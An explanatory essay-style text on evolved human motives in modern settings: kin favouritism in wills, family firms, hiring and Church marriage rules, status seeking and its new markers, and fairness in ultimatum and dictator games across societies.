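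These experiments are better than a questionnaire, but the stakes were small. An Oxford student who held on for 100 seconds earned a brother £2. Students also tend to be emotionally closer to siblings than to cousins, so the results cannot separate genetic relatedness from affection. If people detect kin through years of contact, affection may be how relatedness affects behaviour. In everyday life, people report giving friends and partners at least as much help as siblings, but the siblings' share grows as the help requires more sacrifice.

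In *Inheritance of Wealth as Human Kin Investment* (1987), Smith, Kish and Crawford examined a thousand wills from the Vancouver area. On average, people left about 39% of their estates to children, 37% to spouses and 8% to siblings. Nieces, nephews and grandchildren together received about 8%, cousins less than 1% and unrelated people about 8%. Madsen and colleagues describe the shares as broadly proportional to relatedness.

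Relatedness alone does not explain these bequests, because children received almost five times as much as siblings, who are just as closely related to the deceased. Hamilton's rule can explain the difference, since most people who leave a will are old and their siblings are unlikely to have more children. But siblings may also have received less because many of them had already died. Spouses are not genetic relatives, though a large bequest to a spouse often reaches the couple's children later.

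Convention and law also affect who inherits. In *Bequest Behavior and the Effect of Heirs' Earnings* (1996), Mark Wilhelm found that about two thirds of American parents with several children divided their estates exactly equally, even though their children's incomes differed. Under Hamilton's rule, we would expect parents to leave more to the child who could use the money best. French law reserves part of an estate for the children whatever the parent wants. Wills are therefore good evidence that people still leave most of their wealth to close family, but not that they divide it according to how much each heir would benefit.

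### Family firms

Business owners can pass on control of their companies to relatives, as well as money. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer traced who controlled the twenty largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy economies. Families controlled about 30% of them, and in most of these a family member helped run the company. Founders' families therefore remain important even among companies that could easily hire outside managers.

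It is hard to measure how much a company loses by choosing a relative as its next chief executive. Owners may hand over to a child when the business is doing well, or when it is doing so badly that no outsider wants the job, so simply comparing family and outside successors is misleading. In *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues avoided this problem by studying more than 5,000 successions in Danish companies and comparing departing chief executives whose first child was a boy with those whose first child was a girl.

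When the first child was a boy, a relative took over about 39% of the time, against about 29% when it was a girl. The sex of a first child is a matter of chance, so the two groups of companies should otherwise have been alike. If family succession lowers profitability by four percentage points, a ten-point gap in family succession should produce an average difference in profitability of 0.4 points between the groups. Working backwards from the observed difference, the researchers estimated that family succession reduced operating profit, measured as a share of the company's assets, by at least four percentage points.

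The method assumes that a first-born son affects the company only by making family succession more likely. That could be wrong if, for example, a father who expects his son to take over invests differently years in advance. The estimate also applies only to families whose decision depends on whether they have a son, and these families may be less selective about successors than others. Francisco Pérez-González's *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006) found that profits in American companies fell mostly under heirs who had not attended a selective college, which suggests that the main problem is how families select successors.

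Family control itself need not damage a business. David Sraer and David Thesmar found in *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms* (2007) that French listed companies run by descendants of the founder did better than companies with dispersed ownership. The heirs paid lower wages but protected their workers better from downturns, which suggests that employees accepted less pay in return for security. The French companies may have differed in other ways, so the Danish comparison is better evidence of the effect of choosing a relative.

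A four-point fall in profitability hurts the company, but favouring relatives still serves its evolved function of helping kin, because a son who becomes chief executive usually earns more than he would have elsewhere. The family bears part of the loss through its shares, and other shareholders and employees bear the rest. Loyalty to kin therefore differs from the taste for sugar, which often harms the person who acts on it.

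### Jobs and public offices

Most people have no company to hand down, but many can recommend a relative to an employer. In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers* (2011), Miles Corak and Patrizio Piraino matched Canadian tax records of fathers and sons. About 40% of the young men had at some time worked for an employer their father had also worked for, and between 6% and 9% had the same main employer in adulthood as their father. The share rose sharply among the sons of the highest earners.

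Not all of these sons owed their job to a father's influence. A small town may have only one large employer, and a son may have learned his father's trade. In *When Strong Ties Are Strong* (2014), Francis Kramarz and Oskar Nordström Skans accounted for much of this by comparing Swedish graduates from the same school class whose parents worked in different places. Graduates were much more likely than their classmates to start work at their own parent's workplace, especially if they had little education or unemployment was high. The parents' wages also grew more slowly once their child started there, perhaps in exchange for the job.

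In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers*, Matthew Staiger estimated that working for a parent's employer substantially raises young people's starting pay in the United States. Most of the gain comes from access to companies that generally pay more. He compared young people who entered the labour market when their parents' employers were hiring heavily with others whose parents' employers were not.

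Such help benefits the child, though it probably adds much less to the number of grandchildren than sharing food once did. A first job at a better company raises a young person's income more than their chance of surviving to have children.

Large organisations also let people help relatives at little loss to themselves. A forager who fed a cousin went without that food, whereas a manager who hires an unsuitable cousin passes most of the loss to the employer. The manager's own loss, C in Hamilton's rule, is close to zero, so even a small benefit to a distant relative is enough to satisfy the rule. This may be why organisations that want to hire on merit need rules against favouritism. The Qing emperors of China barred officials from serving in their home provinces, and a British government report of 1854 recommended replacing patronage in the civil service with competitive examinations.

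People can also shift their favouritism to relatives the rules don't cover. The Catholic Church required its clergy to be celibate, so popes had no legitimate sons to promote, and many promoted their nephews. The word "nepotism" comes from the Italian for nephew. The practice was centuries old when Innocent XII restricted it in 1692.

### The medieval Church and European kinship

The same Church may have done far more to weaken kinship among ordinary Europeans. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, argue that most of Europe once had clans, cousin marriage and polygamy, much like other farming societies. From late antiquity, the Western Church (later the Roman Catholic Church) banned one such practice after another. By the early second millennium, it forbade even sixth cousins to marry. It also opposed arranged marriages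 and encouraged newlyweds to set up their own households.

Cousin marriage keeps property within a group and gives its members several overlapping ties to one another. When everyone has to marry outside the group, each child has relatives in two families and can owe full loyalty to neither. The Church also ended legal adoption and concubinage, so a family line without a legitimate heir died out. By about 1500, according to Schulz and colleagues, much of Europe consisted of small households with weak ties to more distant kin. (The anthropologist Jack Goody had suggested in 1983 that the Church benefited because people without heirs often left it their land.)

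To test the argument, Schulz and colleagues calculated how many centuries each country's population had spent under the Western Church, allowing for migration since 1500. They then built a Kinship Intensity Index for ethnic groups around the world, based on five customs: a preference for cousin marriage, polygamy, extended families living together, clans, and marriage within the community. Countries with longer exposure to the Church had less intensive kinship. Their people also scored higher on a combined scale of individualism and impartiality towards strangers, with a correlation of 0.63.

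One part of that scale measures nepotism, using interviews in which business executives in 117 countries judged how far relatives filled senior positions. Nepotism was less common in countries with longer exposure to the Church. The broader pattern also appeared in comparisons between regions within European countries, and between children of immigrants living in the same country. The researchers acknowledge that there is no decisive historical natural experiment to test this, and that other causes may have contributed.

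Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, think existing kinship practices may have helped shape the Church's rules and their spread. Church leaders may have written down changes that were already under way, or rulers of societies with looser kinship may have been readier to adopt the rules. They note that monogamy was probably common in Europe from the Neolithic onwards, thousands of years before Christianity. There is very little evidence about how ordinary Europeans married before the bans, so it is hard to show that the Church changed much.

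They also criticise the measure of exposure, which counts only the years when a country had a Christian leader who had implemented the marriage rules. A society with bishops that ignored the rules does not count as exposed. Exposure therefore partly measures kinship law, which makes a correlation with kinship customs less surprising.

Passmore and Watts make the statistical criticism that countries are not independent cases. Spain and Portugal resemble each other partly because they share a history, so counting them as separate confirmations overstates the evidence. Passmore and Watts used a family tree of languages to allow for shared history. In the original type of analysis, each extra century under the Western Church lowered kinship intensity by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely countries differ). With the language tree included, the figure fell to 0.06.

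Schulz and colleagues had already tried to account for nearby and related countries in another way, and their results mostly held up. Their comparisons within countries are also less exposed to the problem, although Passmore and Watts suspect it could affect those too. If the Church spread mainly among peoples with related languages, controlling for the language tree removes some of the Church's real effect. Passmore and Watts call the tree coarse and their analysis a first pass. The Church probably contributed to the decline of extended kinship in Europe, but its share is uncertain and could be small.

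The United States provides a cleaner test of whether marriage rules can weaken kinship. From the mid-nineteenth century, many states banned first-cousin marriage, at different times. In *Economic Consequences of Kinship* (2023), Ghosh, Hwang and Squires estimated earlier rates of cousin marriage from how often couples shared a surname before marrying. After the bans, people from families with high rates moved off farms and into a wider range of places and occupations. More of them also ended up in institutions for the old, sick or poor, which suggests that their relatives were supporting them less.

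Wage work can have a similar effect without any ban. Passmore and Watts cite research in rural Poland and elsewhere that links growing involvement in markets to weaker kinship ties, as people move for work and rely less on relatives for their living. They use this research to question whether the Church was needed to loosen European kinship. Industrialization may therefore also have weakened extended kinship in places the medieval Church never reached.

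### Cousin marriage and corruption

An official whose relatives mostly marry one another has strong obligations to one closed group and weak ties to everyone else. Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and Kimbrough argue in *Kinship, Fractionalization and Corruption* (2019) that this encourages officials to favour their own group. They found more corruption where cousin marriage was more common, both across countries and within them.

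The best-known measure of rule-breaking in this research comes from New York, where diplomatic immunity long protected United Nations diplomats from having to pay parking fines. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a Harvard University release about the work of Schulz and colleagues, reports that diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get tickets and less likely to pay them. Differences in local policing cannot explain the result, because the diplomats were all in the same city and faced the same lack of penalties. But leaving a fine unpaid doesn't help one's relatives, so it shows at most a weak attachment to impersonal rules.

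Enforcement then changed the diplomats' behaviour very quickly. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel reported in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007) that unpaid violations fell by about 98% after the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates in 2002. The diplomats came from the same families and cultures as before, but the penalty for breaking the rule had risen.

Cousin marriage and corruption could each cause the other. Where courts are corrupt and the state provides no pensions, families have good reason to marry cousins and keep property among people they trust. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by predicting present-day cousin marriage from older marriage customs and exposure to the Church. This works only if exposure to the Church affected corruption through marriage alone, which is hard to believe because the Church also founded schools,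 kept records and shaped law. The link looks real, but nobody has shown how much of it is due to marriage customs.

### Close family and clans

The strongest evidence of family favouritism in jobs and companies comes from Denmark, Sweden and Canada, where national life has not been organised around clans in modern times. These countries have low rates of cousin marriage and comparatively honest governments, but parents there still leave estates to their children, hand companies over to them and find them work. Loyalty to close family can evidently stay strong where clans are weak, and people everywhere say it is among the things that matter most to them.

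Besides affection, a clan needs rules about who belongs, whom members may marry and who controls shared property, and it can include thousands of people who have never lived together. Its boundaries need not follow genetic closeness. Jeon and Buss (2007), in *Altruism towards cousins*, predicted that people would be most willing to help the children of their mother's sister and least willing to help those of their father's brother, and their survey results agreed. Both links to a mother's sister's child run through women, whose motherhood is certain, while both links to a father's brother's child depend on paternity, which is less certain. But a clan that traces descent through men counts the father's brother's children as members and usually excludes the mother's sister's.

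Clans also provide services that other organisations can take over. *The Clan and the Corporation* (Greif and Tabellini, 2017) compares China, where clans ran schools, helped the poor and settled disputes, with Europe, where towns, guilds and religious bodies did much of this work among unrelated people. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of Schulz's co-authors, says in the Harvard release that weaker kin institutions are not simply better, because tight families provide a financial safety net.

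Chinese lineages show how far clan organisation can depend on politics. After 1949 the Communist government confiscated lineage land and put many ancestral halls to other uses. When controls loosened in the 1980s, villagers in parts of southern China rebuilt their halls and updated their genealogies. Lily Tsai found in *Accountability Without Democracy* (2007) that officials tended to provide better roads and schools where one lineage included the whole village and the officials belonged to it. Villages divided among several lineages did not get the same benefit from kinship.

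## Status seeking with modern markers

People often help a relative regardless of his reputation, but help from anyone else depends more on it. In *"It's a Wonderful Life"* (2000), the anthropologist Michael Gurven and his colleagues found that Ache who produced and shared more food than others received more food, from more people, when they were ill or injured. Respect also brought influence over decisions and a better choice of allies and partners. People who seek status are therefore seeking the respect and deference of those they depend on.

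*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. Someone who is confident but incompetent can therefore have high status. Status also varies from group to group, so a surgeon admired throughout the hospital may have little status at home. Income and formal power can bring status but are distinct from it. In a university research group that the paper cites, technical skill earned people status but income did not.

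### Dominance and prestige

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes dominance, where people defer because of force or the threat of force, from prestige, where they defer freely. An employee who thinks her manager is a fool but obeys him because he could fire her is responding to dominance. If she stays late because she admires him and hopes to learn from him, she is responding to prestige. Many other animals have dominance hierarchies, in which weaker individuals give up food or mates to avoid a fight they would probably lose.

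Henrich and Gil-White explain prestige by the human need to learn from others. Suppose a young hunter wants to become a good tracker. He does best by copying the most successful tracker in the camp, but he has to spend a long time near the man to pick up the skill. So he flatters him, carries his load and lets him eat first, and in return the tracker puts up with his company. Once many learners do this, a newcomer who can't yet judge tracking can see whom everyone else defers to and start by copying him. People can therefore learn what their group values by watching who gets attention.

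Psychologists disagree about whether people can still gain status through fear alone. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) used ratings from 2,751 people in 14 countries, who judged how far each of 240 traits, actions and events would raise or lower a man's or a woman's standing among their peers. The list included being physically strong, doing charity work and being unreliable. A separate group of 515 Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them.

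Durkee and colleagues found little sign that fear is an independent route to status. If it is, items that make a person seem dangerous should raise status even after allowing for any benefits they suggest. Both benefit ratings strongly predicted status. Of the two harm ratings, only the ability to harm had a clear effect, and only for men. A one standard deviation increase in that rating went with a 0.11 standard deviation increase in men's status.

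Cheng, Tracy and Henrich objected in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies* that the four ratings overlapped too much. People who seem able to harm others usually also seem willing to, and when two predictors carry nearly the same information, a statistical model can't reliably separate their effects. Cheng and colleagues therefore combined the two harm ratings into one and did the same for benefits. The effect of harm on men's status was now 0.18, clearly above zero. For women it was 0.04, which could be chance.

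This correction makes less difference than the title of their letter suggests. The two harm effects in the original analysis add up to 0.17 for men and 0.05 for women, almost the same as the combined figures. Cheng and colleagues got larger harm effects, between 0.13 and 0.26, when they used only one harm rating and one benefit rating, but those versions leave out some of the information about benefits. In the combined analysis, benefits had more than four times the effect of harm for men (0.78 against 0.18), and the difference was even larger for women.

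Another reason the surveys may miss some of the effect of fear is that they asked about standing in terms such as reputation, and people who obey a violent man don't necessarily think well of him. *Dominance in humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich) suggests that norms and coalitions limit how far anyone can rise by coercion alone, but that formal authority tends to bring out dominance. A manager can frighten her staff without physical strength because the company lets her dismiss them.

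### How widely people seek status

*Human Status Criteria* (Buss, Durkee and colleagues, 2020) found a good deal of agreement in status ratings from 14 countries. Intelligence and honesty raised status everywhere, according to UT Austin's *Social Status Helped and Hindered by the Same Behaviors and Traits Worldwide*. Other criteria varied. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that practising witchcraft lowered status in Zimbabwe and Eritrea but made almost no difference in Estonia, Russia or the United States. A good sense of humour helped a great deal in Poland and only slightly in Eritrea.

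According to figures from Cheng and colleagues, the Americans' judgements of benefit and harm accounted for about 82% of the variation in the status ratings. Durkee and colleagues give 90%, but that includes differences between items and countries that the judgements do not explain. The result is impressive, though some of the agreement was to be expected because the list included items such as being mean or nasty to others, which few people anywhere would admire. Some national samples were also small, with fewer than a hundred people in two countries.

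These ratings show what earns status, but not how much people want it. A review by Anderson and colleagues found that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much others respect them. People also watch for changes in their standing, prefer groups in which they rank higher and react strongly to threats to their position. The pattern held across cultures, ages and personalities, and for both men and women. Wanting to belong does not explain all of this, since a person can be well liked and still have little influence. Some psychologists doubt that the desire for status is a basic motive, partly because income, power and good looks do not strongly predict happiness, but Anderson and colleagues reply that none of these is the same as being respected.

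Much of this evidence is correlational, and cheerful people may find it easier to win respect. For *The Local-Ladder Effect and Subjective Well-Being* (2012), Anderson and other colleagues followed business students as they graduated and moved into new groups. The students' happiness tended to rise if they gained respect in the move and fall if they lost it. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, though happiness could still have affected respect. In the 42-country survey of motives, people rated status well below care for family, but they may be reluctant to admit how much they want to outrank others.

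### How the drive attaches to new markers

Nobody in the ancestral environment could have wanted a credit card, a doctorate or a large online following. Sugar is the same molecule everywhere, so people can inherit a taste for it, but what earned respect must have varied between ancestral groups and changed within a lifetime. Because selection could not have relied on a fixed list of things to want, people needed some way to learn what their own group respected.

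Eli Tyre offers one account of this in a post on the internet forum LessWrong, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. By "aligning" he means that people come to use their own planning to pursue something that selection built them to pursue. He notes that status markers vary widely, from money and technical skill to citation counts and military success, yet people still recognise them and plan careers lasting decades to acquire them. Tyre infers that selection gave the brain a tendency to form a concept of high status from the surrounding culture, and connected that concept to motivation and planning.

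Tyre contrasts status seeking with men's sexual preferences, which he thinks respond to particular visible features associated with health and fertility. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't usually find her less attractive. Tyre argues that no similar list of features could cover everything people do for status. For example, they work hard for a reputation on internet forums, where they never see one another's faces.

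Tyre himself raised one of the main objections in a footnote, which is that the status drive may look successful only because people use the word "status" for whatever the drive now leads them to pursue. Several readers pressed this point, and one added that learning that grooming is a mark of status in some primates had not made him want to be groomed more often. People want human status, a concept humans defined by observing what humans want.

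This objection has less force if the drive's target is defined by ancestral conditions. A scientist whose colleagues seek her advice and support her in disputes gets much the same thing as a respected tracker did, even though citation counts are new. Someone with the highest score in a video game that nobody else plays does not, so under this definition the drive can miss its target, and sometimes does.

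Other readers complained that status explains too much. It could explain why a man spends the evening with friends, but also why he works late instead, since either could improve his standing with the people around him. One reply was that the idea still rules out a lot, because most things a person could do with an evening would impress nobody.

A further objection is that people may want status only for what it brings. No one needs an innate love of money to want a higher salary, and a person with status gets their way more often. In *Social status part 2/2*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, distinguishes this kind of motive from an innate one by comparing loaded guns with cliffs. People avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned that guns are dangerous. They avoid cliff edges for the same reason, but also because they have an innate fear of heights. He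 thinks status resembles cliffs, because being able to lead is useful and people also have innate drives towards it.

Byrnes doubts that people need a concept of status to seek it. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and, at dinner, dream of becoming a film star. He can plan for each goal without noticing that they have anything in common. Tyre replied that people seek prestige in such varied settings that some implicit concept probably guides them.

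Tyre later called his post badly written and restated the argument more narrowly. He now claims only that selection can give people an abstract, learned idea as a long-term goal, and that they then use the rest of their intelligence to work out how to reach it. This still contradicts writers who had argued that selection could only attach motivation to things close to the senses, such as sweetness. Even the narrower claim may be too strong. Another reader pointed out that planning for years towards something is different from having a single, precisely defined goal. People also plan for years to find a partner or have children, and nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether it is what people are aiming for.

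Byrnes's alternative starts from a division of the brain he describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). One part, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything during life. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that the genes specify. Because each brain builds its own concepts as it learns, the genes can't directly pick out the concept of status and make it rewarding.

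In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes proposes that the genes specify something simpler, which he calls Approval Reward. A person gets a burst of reward when someone else feels good while thinking about or dealing with them, and a burst of displeasure when that person feels bad. The effect is strongest when the other person is a friend or someone they admire, and it can reverse when the other person is an enemy. People learn from these rewards which particular things to like. A girl whose friends like baggy jeans gets a warm reaction when she wears them, so she comes to like them too. If her friends stop liking them next year, she will also lose interest.

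Byrnes thinks that imagining approval also produces a little of the reward. In his view, people do this constantly, perhaps thousands of times a day, and often call the resulting feeling pride. This would explain how the drive can operate without an audience. A writer pleased with a good sentence, for example, may be faintly picturing someone else enjoying it. The same habit would also explain why groups come to care intensely about apparently arbitrary things, since each member values them partly because the others do.

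Approval Reward covers prestige but not dominance, which Byrnes attributes to a separate drive to feel feared. It also covers more than prestige. Someone who brings a friend good news enjoys the friend's pleasure at once, even without thinking about how much the friend will admire them later.

The account is still speculative. Byrnes acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. His ideas are also changing quickly. In June 2026 he advised readers to skip his earlier essay on the subject, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, because little of it still seemed worth reading.

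The two accounts predict different responses to flattery. If people pursue a concept of high status, praise from an obvious flatterer should mean little to them, because it doesn't raise their standing. If approval itself is rewarding, they may enjoy it anyway. Byrnes points out that powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers, which fits his account better, though the flatterers may also be useful to them. Tyre's account better explains rivalry. A person who only wanted approval would have no obvious reason to mind when others received just as much of it, but people often do.

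### Credit cards, cars and online approval

In *Status Goods* (2018), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues worked with an Indonesian bank to test how much people want a new marker for its own sake. The bank offered some high-income customers a platinum credit card and others an upgrade with the same benefits but without the platinum name or look. About 21% accepted the platinum card, against 14% for the plain upgrade, and the difference has to come from the label. Customers with platinum cards were also more likely to use them in social settings.

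In a second experiment, which bears on rivalry, Bursztyn and colleagues told some platinum cardholders that the bank had lowered the income needed to qualify for their card. These customers became more interested in upgrading to a more exclusive diamond card. Their own card still worked as before, but it set them apart from fewer people. A desire for approval can explain this on its own only if people admire what is rare. In further experiments, boosting people's self-esteem made them want status goods less, which suggests that buyers were partly trying to feel better about themselves. That result fits well with Byrnes's idea of imagined approval.

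*Conspicuous Consumption and Race* (2009), by Kerwin Kofi Charles, Erik Hurst and Nikolai Roussanov, used American household surveys to study spending on clothes, jewellery and cars, which other people can easily see. Black and Hispanic households spent up to about 30% more on these goods than white households with similar incomes. Different tastes might explain the gap.

Charles and colleagues proposed that racial groups respond in the same way to different circumstances. When most people in someone's group are poor, strangers who know nothing else about them will assume they are poor too, and an expensive car can correct that impression. People in richer groups have less need to do this. Consistent with this explanation, white households spent more on visible goods in states where other white people were poorer, and adjusting for the income of each household's group removed most of the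 racial gap in this spending. States differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove the explanation, but the same pattern within each racial group makes a difference in taste less likely.

Online status markers usually cost nothing to produce and often bring no money. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Jana Gallus studied about 4,000 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia and randomly chose which would receive a symbolic award for their work. Recipients were about 20% more likely to remain active the following month, and some of the effect lasted a year. Most editors use pseudonyms, so the award could do little to impress employers or neighbours.

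Likes seem to affect behaviour in much the same way as other rewards. *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. Users posted more quickly when likes came in at a higher rate, a pattern that matched models of how animals learn to work for food. The same thing happened in an experiment with 176 people on an imitation social network, where the researchers controlled the number of likes.

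Approval can also change what people post. William Brady and colleagues found in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression* (2021) that Twitter users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage later expressed more of it. People can behave this way without a concept of status. They only need to find approval rewarding and repeat whatever gets it, so Byrnes's account explains the online evidence more easily.

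Judging by the effort and money people spend on status, the drive is strong today. Whether status still brings practical help depends on whose respect people win. A carpenter whose neighbours admire his work gets customers, favours and a say in local affairs, much as a skilled hunter did. Strangers who like a woman's photograph online will not look after her when she is ill. Online approval seems to provide many of the cues of respect but much less of the help that used to come with it, although a few people do turn a following into income and influence.

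Status is also relative. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed staff and students at an American university. About half said they would rather earn $50,000 a year where others earned $25,000 than $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. If everyone on a street buys a bigger car, they all pay more and keep the same rank. Rank was relative among our ancestors too, but foragers who competed by hunting or sharing left their camp better fed.

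### Status and the number of children

Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies in *Men's Status and Reproductive Success in 33 Nonindustrial Societies* (2016). Higher-status men did better on measures of reproductive success such as the number of surviving children. The average correlation was 0.19, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between men. In other primates, the correlation was 0.80. Even a weak advantage can have a large evolutionary effect if it lasts for thousands of generations.

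The human figure did not differ significantly between foragers, herders and farmers, or between men who had gained status through strength, hunting, wealth or political influence. According to lecture slides from the University of Utah, whatever a culture values in men is worth striving for. This would help explain why selection favoured a drive that could attach to new markers. The advantage came more from having more children than from keeping more of them alive. Von Rueden and Jaeggi studied only men, so their results don't show how much women gained from status.

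According to the same slides, high-status people in modern industrial societies probably do not have more children, possibly because of birth control, legally enforced monogamy and the cost of children. Recent Nordic data contradict this for men. In *The Relationship Between Life-Course Accumulated Income and Childbearing* (2023), Martin Kolk used Swedish registers to add up the income that people born between 1940 and 1970 received from age 20 to 60. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort.

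Among Swedish women born around 1940, those with higher incomes had fewer children, but among those born around 1970, they had more, largely because women with very low incomes had become less likely to have children. These figures may understate the advantage of a high income for women, since mothers often earn less after a birth. In *Education, Gender, and Cohort Fertility in the Nordic Countries* (2019), Marika Jalovaara and colleagues similarly found that highly educated women used to have clearly fewer children than other women, but that most of this gap has gone.

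In *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans* (2008), Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found that richer British men had more children mainly because poorer men were more likely to have none. Under monogamy, poor men can still go without a partner even though rich men can't have several wives at once.

Fathers might also earn more because they work harder once they have children, or because the same qualities appeal to employers and partners. David Cesarini and colleagues avoided this problem in *Fortunate Families?* (2023) by studying Swedish lottery players, whose winnings depended on luck. Men who won large sums became more likely to marry and less likely to divorce, and they had more children. Women's winnings had no clear effect on how many children they had.

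These results may not apply to kinds of status other than money, or to other countries, most of which support working parents less generously than Sweden. They suggest that higher-status men still have a reproductive advantage in at least one rich society, even though nearly everyone there has a small family. But they don't measure how competing for status affects fertility, because they compare people by the income they ended up with or by lottery wins, which take no effort. Someone who competes for a position for fifteen years and fails to get it may delay having children and gain little from the effort. Competition over education may be one reason families have become smaller.

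## Fairness among strangers and in markets

Foragers could gain respect by sharing, but they also had to settle who got what. A hunter who always accepts the worst cuts of a shared kill goes hungry, but one who always takes the best soon has no one to hunt with. A sense of fairness therefore most plausibly evolved to keep such partnerships going without letting partners take advantage. This is less certain than what parental care evolved to do, because some researchers think fairness evolved to hold whole groups together. On either view, it evolved among people who mostly knew one another and expected to meet again. People in industrial societies spend much of their time dealing with strangers, whom they often treat fairly too.

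### The ultimatum and dictator games

Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game, which has only one round. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum such as $10, and the proposer offers part of it to an anonymous partner, the responder. If the responder accepts the offer, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who cared only about money would accept one dollar, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more. Very few people play this way. *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that university students offer 40% to 45% of the money on average, and most often exactly half. Student responders reject offers of 20% about half the time.

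Proposers in the ultimatum game may make generous offers purely out of self-interest, because they fear rejection. The dictator game removes this fear, since one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result. Students who divide the money usually give between 20% and 30% on average, and the most common choice is to give nothing. Fear of rejection therefore seems to explain much of what students offer in the ultimatum game, but not all of it.

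### A formula for disliking unequal shares

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones with less. In a game for two, a player who gets x while the other gets y has the utility

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Utility measures how much the player values the outcome. The term max(y − x, 0) is how far behind the player is, or zero if the player isn't behind. The number α is how much each dollar behind bothers the player, and β is how much each dollar ahead does. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. They find a β of 1 implausible because a player with that value would be willing to throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead.

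Suppose the proposer offers $2 out of $10 and keeps $8. The responder would be $6 behind, and if each dollar behind feels as bad as losing α dollars, accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects if α is greater than one third. For a woman whose α is 0.5, accepting would be worth 2 − 3 = −1, so she gives up $2 to stop the proposer from getting $8. She would accept $3, because she would be only $4 behind and accepting would be worth 3 − 2 = 1. In general, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a quarter for her, and it stays below a half however large α is.

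Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of values for α that roughly matched the results of ultimatum games. They assumed that 30% of people accept any offer, 30% want at least a quarter of the money, 30% want at least a third and 10% want at least four ninths. A completely selfish proposer who knew this would do best to offer a third. Nine in ten responders would accept, so the proposer would earn an average of $6 from a $10 pot. An offer of a quarter would earn only $4.50, because four in ten would reject it. Selfish people can therefore behave fairly if enough others will punish them for being unfair.

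Competition can instead make fair-minded people behave selfishly. In an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers competed to split a sum of money with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting almost the whole sum. The formula predicts this even if every proposer detests inequality, because a proposer who holds out for an equal split loses to a higher bidder and the outcome is just as unequal.

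Prices in a competitive market are therefore poor evidence of how much buyers and sellers care about fairness. Wages are better evidence, because employees who feel underpaid can work less hard. Fehr and Schmidt cite studies in which firms avoided cutting pay during recessions, largely because they feared that workers would think the cuts unfair and lose morale.

The formula does less well with dictator games, where it predicts that people give either half or nothing. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt could fix this by letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster as the gap widens. They also suggested testing whether the same person behaves consistently across games. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann did so in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011) and found that the formula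 described groups fairly well but was poor at predicting an individual's behavior in one game from their behavior in another.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly all the players in these games were students. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who grow crops in forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered much less than students did and almost never rejected an offer. To find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual, Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. In total, 564 pairs played for stakes worth at least a day's wages. The table gives results for some of these societies.

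| Society | Main livelihood | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | Not comparable |
| Ache, Paraguay | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Gardening | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
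| Machiguenga, Peru | Gardening | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | Gardening | 25% | 0 of 14 |

(On Lamalera, the researcher showed responders made-up offers instead of real ones.)

Henrich and colleagues found that people's behavior in the ultimatum game often resembled how they cooperated and shared in daily life. Machiguenga families provide for themselves and seldom cooperate with others. More than three quarters of their offers were below 30% of the stake, but responders didn't seem to mind. In Lamalera, where a crew divides each whale into fixed shares for the hunters and other villagers, most proposers split the stake equally.

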